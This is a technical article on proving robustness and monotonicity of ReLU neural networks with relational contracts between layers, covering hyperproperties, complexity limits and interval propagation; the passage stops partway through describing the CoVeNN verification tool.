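# Can contracts between layers prove robustness and monotonicity of neural networks?

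## What are robustness and monotonicity claims about, and what is a relational contract?

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove, rather than test, that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some infinite set. Much of this work concerns two properties, robustness and monotonicity. Robustness means that close inputs give close outputs, so adding a little noise to a photograph of a car should not make the network classify it as a truck. Monotonicity means that raising a chosen input feature never lowers the output. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that estimates house prices, which should not put a lower price on a house because it has more rooms.

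Robustness and monotonicity claims both compare a network's behaviour on one input with its behaviour on another. Since a network consists of layers, it may be possible to prove such a comparison by proving a smaller property of each layer and using contracts to combine the results. What each contract must contain depends on the exact robustness or monotonicity claim.

### Networks, scores and distances

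A feedforward network is a function N from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ composed of layers, N = f_L ∘ … ∘ f₁. Each layer multiplies its input by a learned weight matrix, adds a learned bias vector, and applies an activation function to every coordinate, though the last layer usually has no activation. The activation here is the ReLU, max(0, x), which is linear on either side of zero, so the network is piecewise linear. A block is a group of consecutive layers treated as one component.

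A classifier outputs one number per class, called a score, and labels the input with the class that has the largest score. The margin is the gap between the largest and second-largest scores.

Singh and colleagues work through a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two scores:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

s₀ = h₁ + h₂ + 0.5,  s₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ − 1

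At the input (0.3, 0.4), the hidden values are 0.7 and 0, the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the label is 0, and the margin is 0.8.

Two distances are commonly used to define "close". The largest coordinate change, ‖x − x′‖∞, is the maximum of |xᵢ − xᵢ′| over all coordinates. The Euclidean distance, ‖x − x′‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Between (0, 0) and (0.3, 0.4), the largest coordinate change is 0.4 and the Euclidean distance is 0.5. The two can differ much more in high dimensions. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 gives a largest coordinate change of 0.1 and a Euclidean distance of 2.8.

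### Three properties

A classifier N is **locally robust** at a reference input x₀ with radius ε if every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε receives the same label as x₀. Suppose that in the small network x₀ = (0.3, 0.4) and each coordinate can move by up to 0.3. The gap between the scores is s₀ − s₁ = 1.5 − h₁ + 2h₂. On that square h₁ is at most 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 and h₂ is never negative, so the gap is at least 0.2 and the label stays 0. The claim stops being true at radius 0.4, because both scores are 2 at the point (0.7, 0.8).

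**Global robustness** has no reference input. A network is globally robust on a domain D, with parameters ε and δ, if for every pair x, x′ in D

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε implies |N_k(x) − N_k(x′)| ≤ δ for each output k.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states it this way for one output at a time, with D a box. On the unit square, s₀ simplifies to x₁ + max(x₁, x₂) + 0.5, which changes by at most 0.2 when each input changes by at most 0.1. The other score, s₁, has slopes (1, 3) or (2, 2), depending on which input is larger, so it changes by at most 0.4. The network is therefore globally robust with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.4. No smaller δ works, because s₁ rises from 1 to 1.4 between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6).

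The global version of robustness can't require equal labels for all close inputs, as the local version does, because only a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere would satisfy it. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) explains that any two inputs are linked by a chain of close inputs, so if each close pair must share a label, all inputs must. The small network assigns label 0 to (0.74, 0.74) and label 1 to (0.76, 0.76), and any classifier that uses two labels on a box has such a pair. Bounding the scores avoids the problem, as does adding an output class that means "not robust here" or requiring equal labels only where the classifier is confident.

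Output k of a network is **monotone** in feature i on D if N_k(x) ≤ N_k(x′) for every pair x, x′ in D with xᵢ ≤ xᵢ′ and all other features equal. In the small network, s₀ is monotone in x₁ everywhere. It is monotone in x₂ on the unit square but not on the whole plane, since moving from (0, −1) to (0, 0) lowers s₀ from 1.5 to 0.5.

The condition that the other features are equal is easy to omit. Boetius and Leue formalise the opposite property, that the output may not increase as feature i increases, but they constrain only feature i. Read literally, their definition is far too strong. Any two inputs with the same value of feature i would have to give the same output, even if their other features differed, so the output could depend only on feature i.

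### One run or two

Local robustness is a claim about single runs of the network, even though it compares the label of x with the label of x₀. Since x₀ is a constant, we can run the network on it once and record the label. If the label is 0, the claim becomes "every x in this region receives label 0". Boetius and Leue point out that a single execution is then enough to judge whether a given x is a counterexample.

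A single execution can neither prove nor refute a global robustness claim. For example, the values s₁ = 1.4 at (0.6, 0.6) and s₁ = 1 at (0.5, 0.5) together refute every claim with ε = 0.1 and δ below 0.4, but neither value alone refutes any of them. Monotonicity also requires comparing two executions. A house price is too low only relative to the price of a smaller house.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes trace properties from hyperproperties. A trace property is a set of allowed executions, and a system satisfies it if each of its executions belongs to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed systems, so it can depend on how executions relate to one another. A k-safety hyperproperty is one where any violation can be shown with at most k finite executions. Local robustness is then a one-run property (1-safety), while global robustness and monotonicity are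 two-run properties (2-safety). Singh and colleagues, however, list global robustness twice, once under single-execution properties, as local robustness for all reference inputs at once, and once under relational properties. Covering all reference inputs makes it relational, because the reference input x₀ becomes a second variable instead of a constant.

To prove a one-run property, it can be enough to describe which values may occur at the boundary between two layers, but for a two-run property this description usually omits how the two runs' values are related. For example, h₁ ranges from 0 to 2 on the unit square, which implies only that two runs differ by at most 2 at that neuron. If the inputs lie within 0.1 of each other, the true limit is 0.2, and only a statement about pairs of runs can express it.

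Two-run guarantees can also prove a one-run goal. Suppose no score moves by more than δ when the input moves by at most ε. If the margin at x₀ exceeds 2δ, the label cannot change within ε of x₀, because the leading score loses at most δ and a rival gains at most δ. The radius certified this way may be much smaller than the true one. In the small network δ is 4ε, so at (0.3, 0.4), where the margin is 0.8, this argument certifies any radius below 0.1, a quarter of the true one.

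Verification tools were developed for properties of a single run of a network. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the common language in which many solvers receive their problems, assumed a single network with one input and one output. Users who needed several applications of a network had to merge the copies into one model file first. This keeps solvers from sharing bounds across the copies, according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026). Version 2.0 allows several applications in one query. It also gives access to the values in hidden layers, which a query needs to state anything about the boundary between two blocks.

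### Contracts and the chaining rule

A contract states what a component guarantees and what it must assume about its surroundings to do so. Incer, Benveniste and colleagues (2021), in *Hypercontracts*, find that assumptions and guarantees are central to a family of formalisms for designing engineered systems. In program verification, a contract usually takes the form of a Hoare triple {P} C {Q}, which means that if the precondition P holds before the program C runs, and C terminates, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards. A block f of a feedforward network always terminates, so {P} f {Q} means that f(x) satisfies Q whenever x satisfies P.

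Contracts chain. From {P} f {Q} and {Q} g {T} one may infer {P} g ∘ f {T}. The local robustness proof above already has this shape:

- The first layer takes every input with 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.6 and 0.1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.7 to hidden values with 0.1 ≤ h₁ ≤ 1.3 and 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.5.
- The second layer takes all such hidden values to scores with s₀ > s₁.

A relational contract does for pairs what a Hoare triple does for single values. Write f : R ⇒ S if, for every two inputs x and x′ that stand in relation R, the outputs f(x) and f(x′) stand in relation S. R may say something about each input separately (both lie in D) as well as something about the two together (they are at most ε apart), so global robustness and monotonicity are both relational contracts for the whole network. The chaining rule carries over:

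from f : R ⇒ M and g : M ⇒ S, infer g ∘ f : R ⇒ S.

The proof is that f maps inputs related by R to intermediate values related by M, and g maps those to outputs related by S. The guarantee of f only needs to imply the assumption of g. The proof does not show whether a useful intermediate relation M exists for a given network, or how to find one.

A suitable M is easy to guess for monotonicity of s₀ in x₁. Let R be "x₁ ≤ x₁′ and x₂ = x₂′", M be "h₁ ≤ h₁′ and h₂ ≤ h₂′", and S be "s₀ ≤ s₀′". The first layer satisfies R ⇒ M because x₁ enters both sums with weight +1 and a ReLU never reverses an order. The output s₀ satisfies M ⇒ S because both hidden neurons enter it with weight +1. Together these prove R ⇒ S without computing s₀ at any input.

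Relational reasoning about programs first attracted people because it can compare two runs without fully describing what each one computes. *Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations* (Benton, 2004) introduced relational Hoare logic and used it to justify compiler optimisations, treating program properties as relations between states instead of conditions on one state. *Thirty-seven years of relational Hoare logic* (Naumann, 2020) traces many of the rules back to a little-known 1983 paper by Nissim Francez. One of Naumann's examples is a loop that computes factorials. One can prove that a larger input never gives a smaller result, without mentioning factorials, by running two copies of the loop in step and checking that each iteration preserves the order between their variables.

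Security researchers arrived at two-run properties separately. Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer formulated in 1982, requires that the actions of users with access to secrets not affect what other users observe, and no single execution can show whether that holds. Clarkson and Schneider coined "hyperproperty" in 2008 for the general class of such properties. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, includes as an example the engineer's notion of robustness, that a system stays close to its expected course under disturbance.

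Relational reasoning is in one respect easier for neural networks than for ordinary programs. Much of the difficulty with ordinary programs is alignment, which means choosing which step of one run to compare with which step of the other. For example, the two runs may repeat their loops a different number of times. Researchers are still working on alignment, as in *Alignment Complete Relational Hoare Logics for Some and All* (Nagasamudram, Banerjee and Naumann, 2025). A feedforward network has no loops, and any two runs pass through the same layers in the same order, so the obvious alignment is to compare them layer by layer. The remaining difficulty is in the ReLUs, where a neuron may be positive in one run and zero in the other.

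### Why prove things in pieces

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it decides every instance, given enough time. (Boetius and Leue instead use "soundness" to mean that answers in both directions are correct, and "completeness" to mean termination.) A sound but incomplete verifier may fail to prove a true claim. Singh and colleagues show this on the small network by bounding each score separately over the square of radius 0.3. They find that s₀ is at least 0.6 and s₁ is at most 1.6. These bounds don't rule out s₁ exceeding s₀, so they can't prove that the label never changes, although it never does.

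Convex relaxation replaces the graph of a ReLU with a larger convex region, often a triangle, so that a solver can work with linear inequalities alone. This is sound but loses precision, because the region contains points that the ReLU never produces. For example, if the input ranges from −0.7 to 0.5, the triangle allows outputs up to about 0.29 at input 0, where the true output is 0.

Branch and bound splits an unsolved verification problem into cases, usually by whether the input to one ReLU is positive or negative. It then bounds each case again, with that ReLU now linear. It keeps splitting until it has settled every case or found a real counterexample. On ReLU networks, this can make an incomplete method complete for one-run properties.

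Robustness verification for ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, and the number of on/off patterns a verifier may have to check doubles with every ReLU. Forty ReLUs have up to 2⁴⁰ patterns, about a trillion, whereas two blocks of twenty have up to about a million each. These are worst-case counts, and good solvers visit far fewer patterns, but they explain the appeal of cutting a network at a boundary and verifying the halves separately. This requires a relation at the cut that is strong enough to verify the second half and can still be proved for the first.

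Contracts can also be reused. If several classifiers share the same early layers, one contract for those layers serves all of them. A contract can also be reused when another layer changes. Suppose someone retrains the last layer of the small network and s₀ becomes 3h₁ + h₂. The contract R ⇒ M for the first layer still holds, so the new proof of monotonicity in x₁ only requires checking that 3 and 1 are not negative, whereas a proof about the whole network at once would have to be redone from the start.

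In larger systems, the network is one component among several. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a chain in which a perception component guarantees a bound on the error of its estimates, and a planning component guarantees safe behaviour if its inputs meet certain assumptions. Each team can verify its own component, and the system-level check is whether the perception component's guarantees imply the planning component's assumptions.

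## Does a layer-by-layer proof always exist, and how hard is it to find?

The chaining rule turns a proof about a network into proofs about its blocks, given an intermediate relation for each boundary. In principle, every true relational claim about a network has such a layer-by-layer proof, and suitable intermediate relations follow directly from the definition of a relational contract. But these relations may be enormous, the chosen contract language may be unable to express them, and checking them may be as hard as checking the claim about the whole network.

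### The exact intermediate relation

Let N = g ∘ h, where h is the first block and g is the rest of the network, and let R and S be the relations on inputs and outputs. Let T be the set of all pairs of intermediate values that two related inputs can produce:

T = {(h(x), h(x′)) : x and x′ stand in relation R}.

Then h : R ⇒ T always holds, and g : T ⇒ S holds exactly when N : R ⇒ S does.

By definition, T contains (h(x), h(x′)) whenever x and x′ are related by R, so h : R ⇒ T. Suppose that N : R ⇒ S. Every pair in T has the form (h(x), h(x′)) for some x and x′ related by R, and g maps this pair to (N(x), N(x′)), which is in S. So g : T ⇒ S. Conversely, the chaining rule gives N : R ⇒ S from the contracts on h and g. For a network with more layers, we can apply the same argument to g and get one relation for each boundary between layers.

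We can also work backwards from the output. Let W be the set of all pairs (u, u′) for which g(u) and g(u′) stand in relation S. Then g : M ⇒ S holds exactly when M ⊆ W, so W is the weakest relation that guarantees S after applying g. Similarly, h : R ⇒ M holds exactly when T ⊆ M. An intermediate relation M therefore proves the claim if and only if T ⊆ M ⊆ W. If the claim is false, T is not contained in W and no such M exists. If it is true, the practical question is whether some simple relation lies between T and W.

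A layer-by-layer proof exists for the small network from the previous section, where h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), s₀ = h₁ + h₂ + 0.5 and s₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ − 1. We already know that, on the unit square, s₀ changes by at most 0.2 and s₁ by at most 0.4 when each input changes by at most 0.1. Each hidden neuron can change by up to 0.2, but the condition "|Δh₁| ≤ 0.2 and |Δh₂| ≤ 0.2", where Δ is the change from one run to the other, is too weak to serve as M. It allows (h₁, h₂) to be (0, 0) in one run and (0.2, 0.2) in the other, which changes s₀ by 0.4.

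But the two neurons can't both change by 0.2 at once. If the inputs change by a and b, then |Δh₁| ≤ |a + b| and |Δh₂| ≤ |a − b|. The sum |a + b| + |a − b| is twice the larger of |a| and |b|, so it is at most 0.2. So |Δh₁| + |Δh₂| ≤ 0.2 holds after the first layer, and it implies both bounds.

### Why the exact relation is rarely usable

T can have exponentially many convex pieces. Take a layer with n inputs between −1 and 1 that computes pᵢ = max(0, xᵢ) and qᵢ = max(0, −xᵢ) for each input xᵢ, and consider the 2ⁿ inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. If two of them differ in coordinate i, the midpoint of their hidden values has pᵢ = qᵢ = ½. No input produces that, because pᵢ or qᵢ is always zero. So no two of these 2ⁿ inputs have hidden values in the same convex piece of the reachable set, and describing the set as a union of convex pieces takes at least 2ⁿ of them, which is more than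 a billion for 30 inputs and 60 ReLUs. T is no simpler for a robustness claim, since it contains every reachable point paired with itself.

With few inputs the count grows more slowly, but it is still large. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) give an upper bound of order n^((ℓ−1)d) on the number of linear regions of a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n neurons per hidden layer. For five inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the bound is on the order of 10²⁰, and considering a pair of runs squares it.

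A richer contract language can describe T briefly. In the example with 2ⁿ pieces, the ranges and the condition "pᵢ = 0 or qᵢ = 0" for each i are enough. More generally, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that all of a network's neuron values can be defined by a formula about as long as the network, made only of linear equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or". We could then define T by "there are related inputs x and x′ with u = h(x) and u′ = h(x′)". But this formula contains a copy of the first block, so checking g against it means verifying the whole network again.

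Methods based on convex relaxation work only with convex sets. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that true claims can then become unprovable. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1:

u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),  u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

y = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

Four more ReLUs can compute the output y, which is never below 1. If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so y is at least 1. If one of them is zero, its term alone contributes 1. But the input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both of these points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where y = 0. A proof that encloses the intermediate values in a convex set therefore can't establish any lower bound above 0.

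Larger output weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Mao and colleagues also prove that the problem persists when a method handles several layers jointly, as long as it covers no more than a fixed fraction of the layers, even if that fraction is 99%. They extend the result to sigmoid and tanh activations. The limitation also applies to relational contracts, since a claim about one run is a relational claim in which both relations ignore the second run.

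One way around it is to split the inputs into regions that remain convex after every layer, which is a form of branch and bound. The other is to rewrite the network as an equivalent one that convex sets can bound exactly. Such a rewriting always exists, but the general construction appends layers that clip the output to its exact range, so one must already know the bounds one wants to prove.

Even a short contract can be hard to check. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, for networks with one hidden layer and one output, it is co-NP-hard (a term explained in a later subsection) to decide whether the output always stays below a threshold. Because this output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons plus a constant, the result also covers a single ReLU layer whose contract guarantees one linear inequality over its neurons. Bounds on individual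 neurons are much easier to compute. One linear program bounds a neuron in a single run, and a handful bound its change between two runs by covering the cases where the neuron is on or off in each run. Guarantees that link many neurons are the hard ones to check. The guarantee |Δh₁| + |Δh₂| ≤ 0.2 also links neurons, but it is easy to check because there are only two.

### Three things "modular" can mean

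Someone who asks for a modular proof may want any of the following:

- **Expressible contracts.** The chosen language can state every intermediate relation at a manageable length.
- **Separate checking.** A verifier can check each block against its own contract without access to the other blocks.
- **Independent choice.** The author of a block can choose its contract without seeing the other blocks.

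The exact relation T depends only on h and R, so it can be chosen without knowing anything about g, but it has no manageable description. Contracts in a simple language are easier to describe, but choosing the right one depends on what the next block requires.

For example, in the small network, the relation "h₁ ≤ h₁′ and h₂ ≤ h₂′" was enough to prove that s₀ is monotone in x₁. On the unit square s₁ is also monotone in x₁, but this relation isn't enough to prove it, because h₂ enters s₁ with weight −1. If h₂ rises from 0 to 1 while h₁ stays the same, the relation holds but s₁ falls by 1. The stronger relation 0 ≤ Δh₂ ≤ Δh₁ is enough. The first layer satisfies it on the unit square because raising x₁ by t raises h₁ by t and h₂ by at most t. The score s₁ then rises by 2Δh₁ − Δh₂, which is at least Δh₁. Someone who had seen only s₀ would have had no reason to include Δh₂ ≤ Δh₁ in the contract.

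Checking blocks separately is still useful even when their contracts are not chosen independently. An algorithm could inspect the whole network to find the contracts, and separate machines could then check the blocks.

### What relational program verification contributes

Researchers in program verification faced the same problem earlier. One of their tools is the product program, a single program that simulates two runs of the original so that ordinary Hoare logic can prove relational properties. Barthe, Crespo and Kunz developed the idea in a 2011 paper. The equivalent for neural networks is two copies of the network placed side by side.

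Nagasamudram (2021), in *Alignment Completeness for Relational Hoare Logics*, calls reasoning through product programs unsatisfactory in general, because much depends on how the product interleaves the two runs. Suppose we want to prove the trivial claim that equal inputs to a network N give equal outputs. If the two runs advance together, it is enough to assert at every layer boundary that their values are equal, whatever N computes. If the second run starts only after the first has finished, the intermediate assertion has to relate the first run's output y to the second run's input x′. The only assertion that works in general is y = N(x′), which is a full description of the network. Nagasamudram and colleagues write that in such proofs the intermediate assertion may have to "remember everything" about the program.

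A logic is complete if it can prove every true claim. Naumann observes that adding a single rule, for running one program after the other, to a complete ordinary Hoare logic already yields a complete relational logic. So completeness alone can't distinguish a useful relational logic from a useless one. An alternative criterion, alignment completeness, requires that whenever a proof exists for some way of interleaving the runs, the logic has a proof with essentially the same assertions. Nagasamudram and colleagues note that Benton's 2004 rules meet this criterion for two programs that have the same structure and advance in step. Comparing two runs of a network layer by layer is a case of this, with the chaining rule as the rule for sequences.

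So the main obstacle to layer-by-layer proofs is the expressiveness of the assertion language, not the rules of inference. The usual completeness theorems for program logics assume that the language can express whatever relation a proof needs, which is hard to ensure for neural networks.

Relational verification can already check the procedures of ordinary programs separately. *Modular Product Programs* (Eilers, Müller and Hitz, 2020) gives a construction that lets callers rely on a procedure's relational contract without looking inside the procedure. *An Efficient VCGen-based Modular Verification of Relational Properties* (2024) generates one set of logical conditions to check that each procedure's body respects its contract and another to check the code that calls the procedure. Someone still has to supply the contracts. A programmer often knows what a procedure is for, but the neurons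 of a trained layer have no documented purpose from which to derive a contract.

### Hypercontracts

Relational logics generally compare a fixed number of runs, as Finkbeiner notes. The hypercontracts of Incer and colleagues allow any hyperproperty as an assumption or guarantee. A component is a set of behaviours, and a hypercontract consists of a set of acceptable environments and a set of acceptable implementations. Three operations matter most here:

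- **Refinement.** One contract refines another if it accepts at least the same environments and permits only implementations that the other also permits.
- **Composition.** The composition of two contracts is the most specific contract that any combination of their implementations is sure to satisfy. Its environments must also give each component the surroundings it needs.
- **Quotient.** Given a contract for the whole system and one for the parts that already exist, the quotient is the most permissive contract for the missing part.

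For two blocks in sequence, the quotient describes what the second block must satisfy, given what we know about the first. If all we know about the first block is R ⇒ M and the network must satisfy R ⇒ S, it is enough for the second block to satisfy M ⇒ S.

The running example of Incer and colleagues is a digital circuit with a public input, a secret input and one output. For users without privileges, the output may depend only on the public input. A set of allowed behaviours can't express this. A circuit that always outputs 0 is secure, and so is one that always outputs 1, so each individual behaviour must be allowed. But then a circuit that outputs the secret bit is allowed as well. (The paper instead uses a component with two behaviours, one where the public bit, secret bit and output are all 1 and one where they are all 0. This component does not violate the paper's own definition of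 non-interference, because its output is also a function of the public bit.)

The designers already have two parts. Part 1 computes the right function f* of the public input when the secret is zero, and part 2 does so when it is not. Neither is safe on its own. For example, part 1 could output the secret whenever the secret is not zero. The quotient then requires the missing third part to make the final output a function of the public input alone whenever the first two parts behave as specified. A switch that forwards the output of part 1 when the secret is zero and that of part 2 otherwise meets this requirement. The final output is then always f* of the public input, even though the switch reads the secret and contains no information about f*.

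Computing with hypercontracts requires finite descriptions, which Incer and colleagues provide for some downward-closed properties. A property is downward-closed if removing behaviours from a component that satisfies it never causes a violation. The properties they cover are fully described by their maximal components, those to which no behaviour can be added without a violation. Composing a property that has k maximal components with one that has k′ gives a property with at most kk′, while the quotient of the first by the second can have up to k^k′. Even in the circuit, the number of maximal components grows quickly. Non-interference has one for each function of the public input, so an 8-bit public input and a 1-bit output give 2²⁵⁶.

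For real-valued networks, there may be no finite description of this kind. Under global robustness with bound δ, the constant functions 0, 2δ, 4δ and so on are each robust, but a component that contains two of them gives outputs at least 2δ apart for the same input, which violates the bound. Each function therefore needs its own maximal component, so there are infinitely many. The same argument works for monotonicity. The algebra correctly defines what it means to combine or refine contracts for networks, but one still has to find a compact relation for a trained layer and check that the layer satisfies it.

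### How hard it is to check the claims

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. It is in co-NP if every "no" answer has one. Monotonicity of a ReLU network is in co-NP, because a violation has a short certificate. Once we know which ReLUs are on and off in the two runs, linear programming can find the offending inputs. Wurm shows that the problem is also co-NP-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. (A problem that is only known to be at least this hard is called co-NP-hard.) Local robustness has the same complexity. (The NP-completeness mentioned earlier refers to the search for a counterexample.)

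The proof starts from a logical formula in which each clause joins three literals by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. Deciding that no assignment satisfies such a formula is a standard co-NP-complete problem. Wurm builds a ReLU network with one real input per variable:

1. For a variable with input z, the literal a gets the value 2z − 1 and its negation the value 1 − 2z, both clipped to the range from 0 to 1. At most one of them is positive, and at z = ½ both are zero.
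2. Each clause gets the sum of its three literals, again clipped to the range from 0 to 1.
3. The network adds up the m clause values, subtracts m − 1 and applies a ReLU. Call the result g(z).

If some assignment satisfies the formula, the corresponding input makes every clause value 1, so g(z) = 1. If no assignment does, g is zero everywhere. Rounding each input to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that leaves some clause false. All three literals in that clause had value zero before the rounding, so the sum of the clause values was at most m − 1.

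We add one more input t between 0 and 1 and let the output be ReLU(g(z) − t). If g is zero everywhere, the output is always zero, which counts as monotone in t. If g(z) = c > 0 for some z, then for that z the output is c at t = 0 and 0 at t = c, so raising t lowers it. The network is therefore monotone in t exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

Formulas with one variable and one-literal clauses can be checked by hand. For the formula "a", g(1) = 1, and the output falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1. The formula "a and not a" has two clauses, and at most one of them is positive at any input. Their sum never exceeds 1, so g is zero everywhere and the network is monotone.

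We can cut this network just before its last neuron. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, a very short intermediate relation works, namely that g = 0 in both runs and 0 ≤ t ≤ t′. Checking the last neuron against this relation is trivial, but checking the first block means proving that g is zero everywhere, which is the original logical problem. Choosing another relation doesn't help, because any relation strong enough to verify the last neuron must exclude the pair of runs where t = 0, t′ = c, and g has the same positive value c in both.

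The same construction limits every contract language. If some language had a polynomial-length layer-by-layer proof for every true monotonicity claim, checkable in polynomial time, then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability. NP would then equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. This limit also applies to proofs about the whole network at once, so it gives no reason to prefer them to contracts.

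These results concern the worst case, and trained networks are not built to encode logic problems. Adding a small random perturbation to each weight and bias doesn't remove the difficulty, though. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on such perturbed networks unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. Trained networks may still have structure that makes them easier to verify.

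Wurm notes that earlier work on rules extracted from networks had already shown that checking monotonicity of ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. The new construction uses only ReLUs and extends to other activations. For the usual sigmoidal activations, checking monotonicity is at least as hard as the universal theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial conditions holds for all real values of its variables. That problem is at least as hard as anything in co-NP and probably harder. According to Wurm, this explains why existing monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or are incomplete.

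Limits on how much a network's output can change are also hard to compute. According to Froese and colleagues, computing the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network (the largest ratio of output distance to input distance) is NP-hard with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, even approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard.

Cutting a network into shallow blocks does not avoid the problem, because much of the difficulty comes from the number of inputs. Froese and colleagues study the problem of deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives a positive output. They prove that no algorithm can solve it in time f(d) times a polynomial in the network's size, for any function f of the input dimension d, unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal, which is considered unlikely. For a block in the middle of a network, d is the number of neurons at the cut, often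 hundreds, and comparing two runs doubles the number of inputs.

Froese and colleagues also derive a more precise bound, that the exponent of the running time must grow in proportion to d. This bound no longer has any support because it assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the satisfiability problem for three-literal clauses (3-SAT) takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it independently. The results on NP-hardness, co-NP-completeness and W[1] do not depend on the hypothesis.

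Researchers have begun to rebuild the lost bounds on weaker assumptions. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, derives some from the assumption that FPT and W[1] differ. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, use the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which allows algorithms slightly faster than exponential. The refutation does not make verification faster in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

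## Can interval contracts between blocks prove local robustness?

Local robustness is a property of individual runs of the network, so a contract at a layer boundary only has to specify which values can occur there. The simplest such contract gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound, which together define a box with sides parallel to the axes. Boxes take little memory to store and little computation to compare, and a tool from 2025 used them to prove robustness claims about a network with 110 layers. Their main weakness is that they can't represent how one neuron's value depends on another's.

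### Interval propagation

Interval propagation computes the box for each layer from the box for the layer before it. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, define it by replacing each operation in the network with its interval version:

- To add two intervals, add their lower ends and add their upper ends.
- To multiply an interval by a constant, multiply both ends, and swap them if the constant is negative.
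- To apply a ReLU, apply it to both ends.

Each rule produces an interval that contains every possible result, so each layer satisfies a contract of the form "inputs in this box give outputs in that box". The chaining rule combines these contracts into a sound proof about the whole network. Nobody has to guess a contract, and the computation takes about as long as a few ordinary runs of the network.

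The first section's proof that the small network is locally robust was of this kind. It worked because its last step bounded the gap between the scores. Bounding each score separately failed because it combined the lowest s₀, which requires h₁ = 0.1, with the highest s₁, which requires h₁ = 1.3. Verifiers therefore usually add the property to the network as an extra last layer.

### What a box loses

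The same kind of error occurs at hidden layers. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and take two neurons u = max(0, 1 + x) and v = max(0, 1 − x). Their sum is always 2, so the pair (u, v) moves along the line segment from (0, 2) to (2, 0). The smallest box around this segment is the square from 0 to 2 in both directions, which includes the corners (0, 0) and (2, 2) that no input produces. If the next layer computes u + v − 1, the true value is always 1, but interval propagation gives the range from −1 to 3. The error arises because the box does not capture that v falls when u rises. The ReLUs do not cause it, since both are on for every x in the range.

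This loss can grow exponentially with depth. Let a and b lie between −1 and 1. Suppose one layer computes p = a + b and q = a − b, and the next computes (p + q)/2 and (p − q)/2, which are a and b again. (Biases can keep all the ReLUs active, and the following layer can subtract them.) Interval propagation bounds p and q by ±2, and then the two outputs by ±2 as well, which is twice their true range. After ten such pairs of layers, the bounds are 1,024 times too wide.

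The box can widen even more when layers have more neurons. In a similar pair of layers with 64 neurons each, the first layer computes 64 different sums of all the inputs with plus and minus signs, and the second recovers the inputs from these sums. If the inputs lie between -1 and 1, each sum can be as large as 64 in absolute value. The second layer adds or subtracts all 64 sums and divides by 64, so each pair of layers makes the box 64 times wider. Trained layers are not designed to widen the box this much, but they also mix positive and negative weights.

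Contracts between blocks can avoid much of this loss. If we treat each pair of layers as one block and analyse it exactly, the box stays at ±1 however many pairs there are. But a single cut in the middle of a pair makes the box twice as wide. So a method that uses boxes only at the cuts can be much more precise than interval propagation, but its precision depends on how many cuts there are and where.

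### How CoVeNN finds its contracts

Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, built a tool of this kind called CoVeNN. It relies on an existing verifier to analyse each block. They tried two, NeuralSAT and αβ-CROWN, which both combine convex relaxation with branch and bound and run on graphics processors (GPUs). The verifier can use all its techniques inside a block, but only a box passes from one block to the next. CoVeNN works as follows:

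1. **Choose the cuts.** It prefers cuts at the inputs of layers, cuts that cross few neurons, cuts late in the network, and blocks as large as the verifier can handle.
2. **Compute coarse first bounds.** The verifier computes a box for the output of each block from the box for the previous one. If the last block already satisfies the property, the proof is complete.
3. **Sample.** For each neuron at a cut, a gradient-based search looks for the smallest and largest values that the block can produce from its input box. The true range is at least as wide as what the search finds.
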